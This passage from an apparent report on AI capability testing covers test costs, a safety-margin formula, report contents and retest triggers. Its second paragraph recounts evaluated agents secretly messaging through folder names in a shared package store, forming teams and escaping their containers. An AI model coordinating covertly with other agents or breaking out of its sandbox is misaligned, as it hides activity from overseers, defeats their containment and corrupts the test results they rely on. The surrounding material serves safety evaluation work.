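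For some tests, labour is a bigger problem than money. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at about $168 each would cost roughly $2,000, but the network took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Laboratory trials need staff, equipment and months of work. Epoch also found that its realistic tasks took more work to grade than ordinary benchmarks.

The most serious drawback is the risk to real systems. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when agents in OpenAI's evaluations found that they could create folders in a shared store of software packages and pass messages through the folder names. Eichhorn and colleagues report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, that some formed teams, and that together they found a way out of their containers. Their communication also made the test results less reliable, because a score that testers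 attributed to one agent could include help from hundreds of others.

A simulated network with the internet switched off avoids most of this danger but is somewhat less realistic. Testers can sensibly begin with isolated tests, move to a simulation with copies of the important services, and connect to real services only when the earlier results show that people could reverse any damage. Cheap isolated tests also remain the best way to compare many models or notice a trend. Running a laboratory trial on every new version of a chatbot would be wasteful.

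### How long a safety margin lasts

Even a good test measures the surroundings of a particular month. Developers can allow for later improvements by requiring a gap between the measured score and the level they consider dangerous. If the danger threshold is *D*, the measured score is *S*, the test understated ability by *u* points, and better scaffolds add *g* points a month, then the model reaches the threshold after

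*T* = (*D* − *S* − *u*) / *g* months.

In an invented example, the threshold is 60, the model scores 45, and scaffolds add 2 points a month. If the test was accurate, the model reaches the threshold in 15/2 = 7.5 months. If the true score was 53, as in the earlier example with eight removable failures, it takes 7/2 = 3.5 months. The 8-point error therefore cuts the time by more than half. The table shows the months needed at other rates of improvement.

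| Gain per month | Accurate test | Test 8 points too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 15 | 7 |
| 2 points | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 points | 3.75 | 1.75 |

A developer needs some of this time to act. If a new test takes two months and adding safeguards takes another month, the developer in the 3.5-month case has to start the new test within two weeks. The formula also gives the highest acceptable score. To stay below 60 for six months, with an error of 8 and a gain of 2 points a month, the model must score no more than 60 − 8 − 12 = 40, so a score of 45 is too high.

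The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. Testers can estimate *u* by giving a fresh team more time and seeing how much the score rises, though that team may miss something too. They can estimate *g* from how older models have scored in newer scaffolds, but improvements may arrive in jumps. A scaffold that added 36 points, as Claude Code did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, would take the invented model from 45 to 81 in a day. A margin large enough for every possible jump would rule out almost everything, so developers also need to watch for new scaffolds and be able to respond.

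The threshold also depends on the surroundings. A score of 60 may be dangerous while most companies have unrepaired flaws, but much less dangerous once they have fixed them. Defenders can therefore gain time by raising *D*, even if nobody can slow the growth of *S*.

### What a report should state and when to test again

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing what surrounded the model during the test. A useful report would list each part of those surroundings and the changes that would make the result out of date.

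| Part | What the report should state | Change that calls for a new test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Exact version, extra training, and which safeguards were on | A new version or further training |
| Scaffold | Code or version, prompts, and limits on time and tokens | A scaffold that clearly beats the tested one, or much higher limits |
| Tools and data | Every tool, network access, stored data and known faults | A new tool, live web access or a new private database |
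| Other agents and people | Number of agents, anything they could share, and human help | Use in teams, shared memory or expert users |
| Outside resources | Starting access, defenders, equipment and money | Control of accounts, machines or a laboratory |

The report should also give the number of attempts, all the scores, and a curve showing how the score changes with the amount of computing used. It should say how reviewers classified the failures and whether they found cheating. AISI's account of its setup error is a good example, because readers can see that the result is more about movement inside a network than entry from outside. In dangerous fields, developers may need to keep some prompts and tools secret, but they can give these to a government tester and publish a general description.

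Some of these triggers already appear in written rules. Under the EU Code, developers must update their safety reports when, for example, a model gets new tools or more computing per answer, or when its use in products changes materially. They must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation. In the invented example, a six-month interval would be too long, since the model could reach the threshold in 3.5 months.

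A better rule would combine a deadline with a small warning test. Each month the developer could run a few harmless tasks with the best public scaffold. A full test would begin if the score rose by more than an agreed amount, such as 4 points, or once half of the estimated margin had passed. In the example, the full test would begin after 1.75 months at the latest. An incident or a failed safeguard should also trigger a full test immediately.

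METR argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals. It considers this a much more promising way to address the risk that models act against their developers' wishes than the usual practice of testing one model at its public release. A release test would miss the months a company may spend using a model internally beforehand, giving it new permissions and connecting it to other agents.

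Responsibility for testing is hardest to assign when different organisations supply the model and its surroundings. The developer may not know that a customer has connected the model to a laboratory robot, and the customer may not be able to test for dangerous skills. One workable arrangement would be for the developer to publish a list of the surroundings in which it has tested the model. A customer who wanted to use the model in other surroundings would then have to run a further test or ask the developer to run one.
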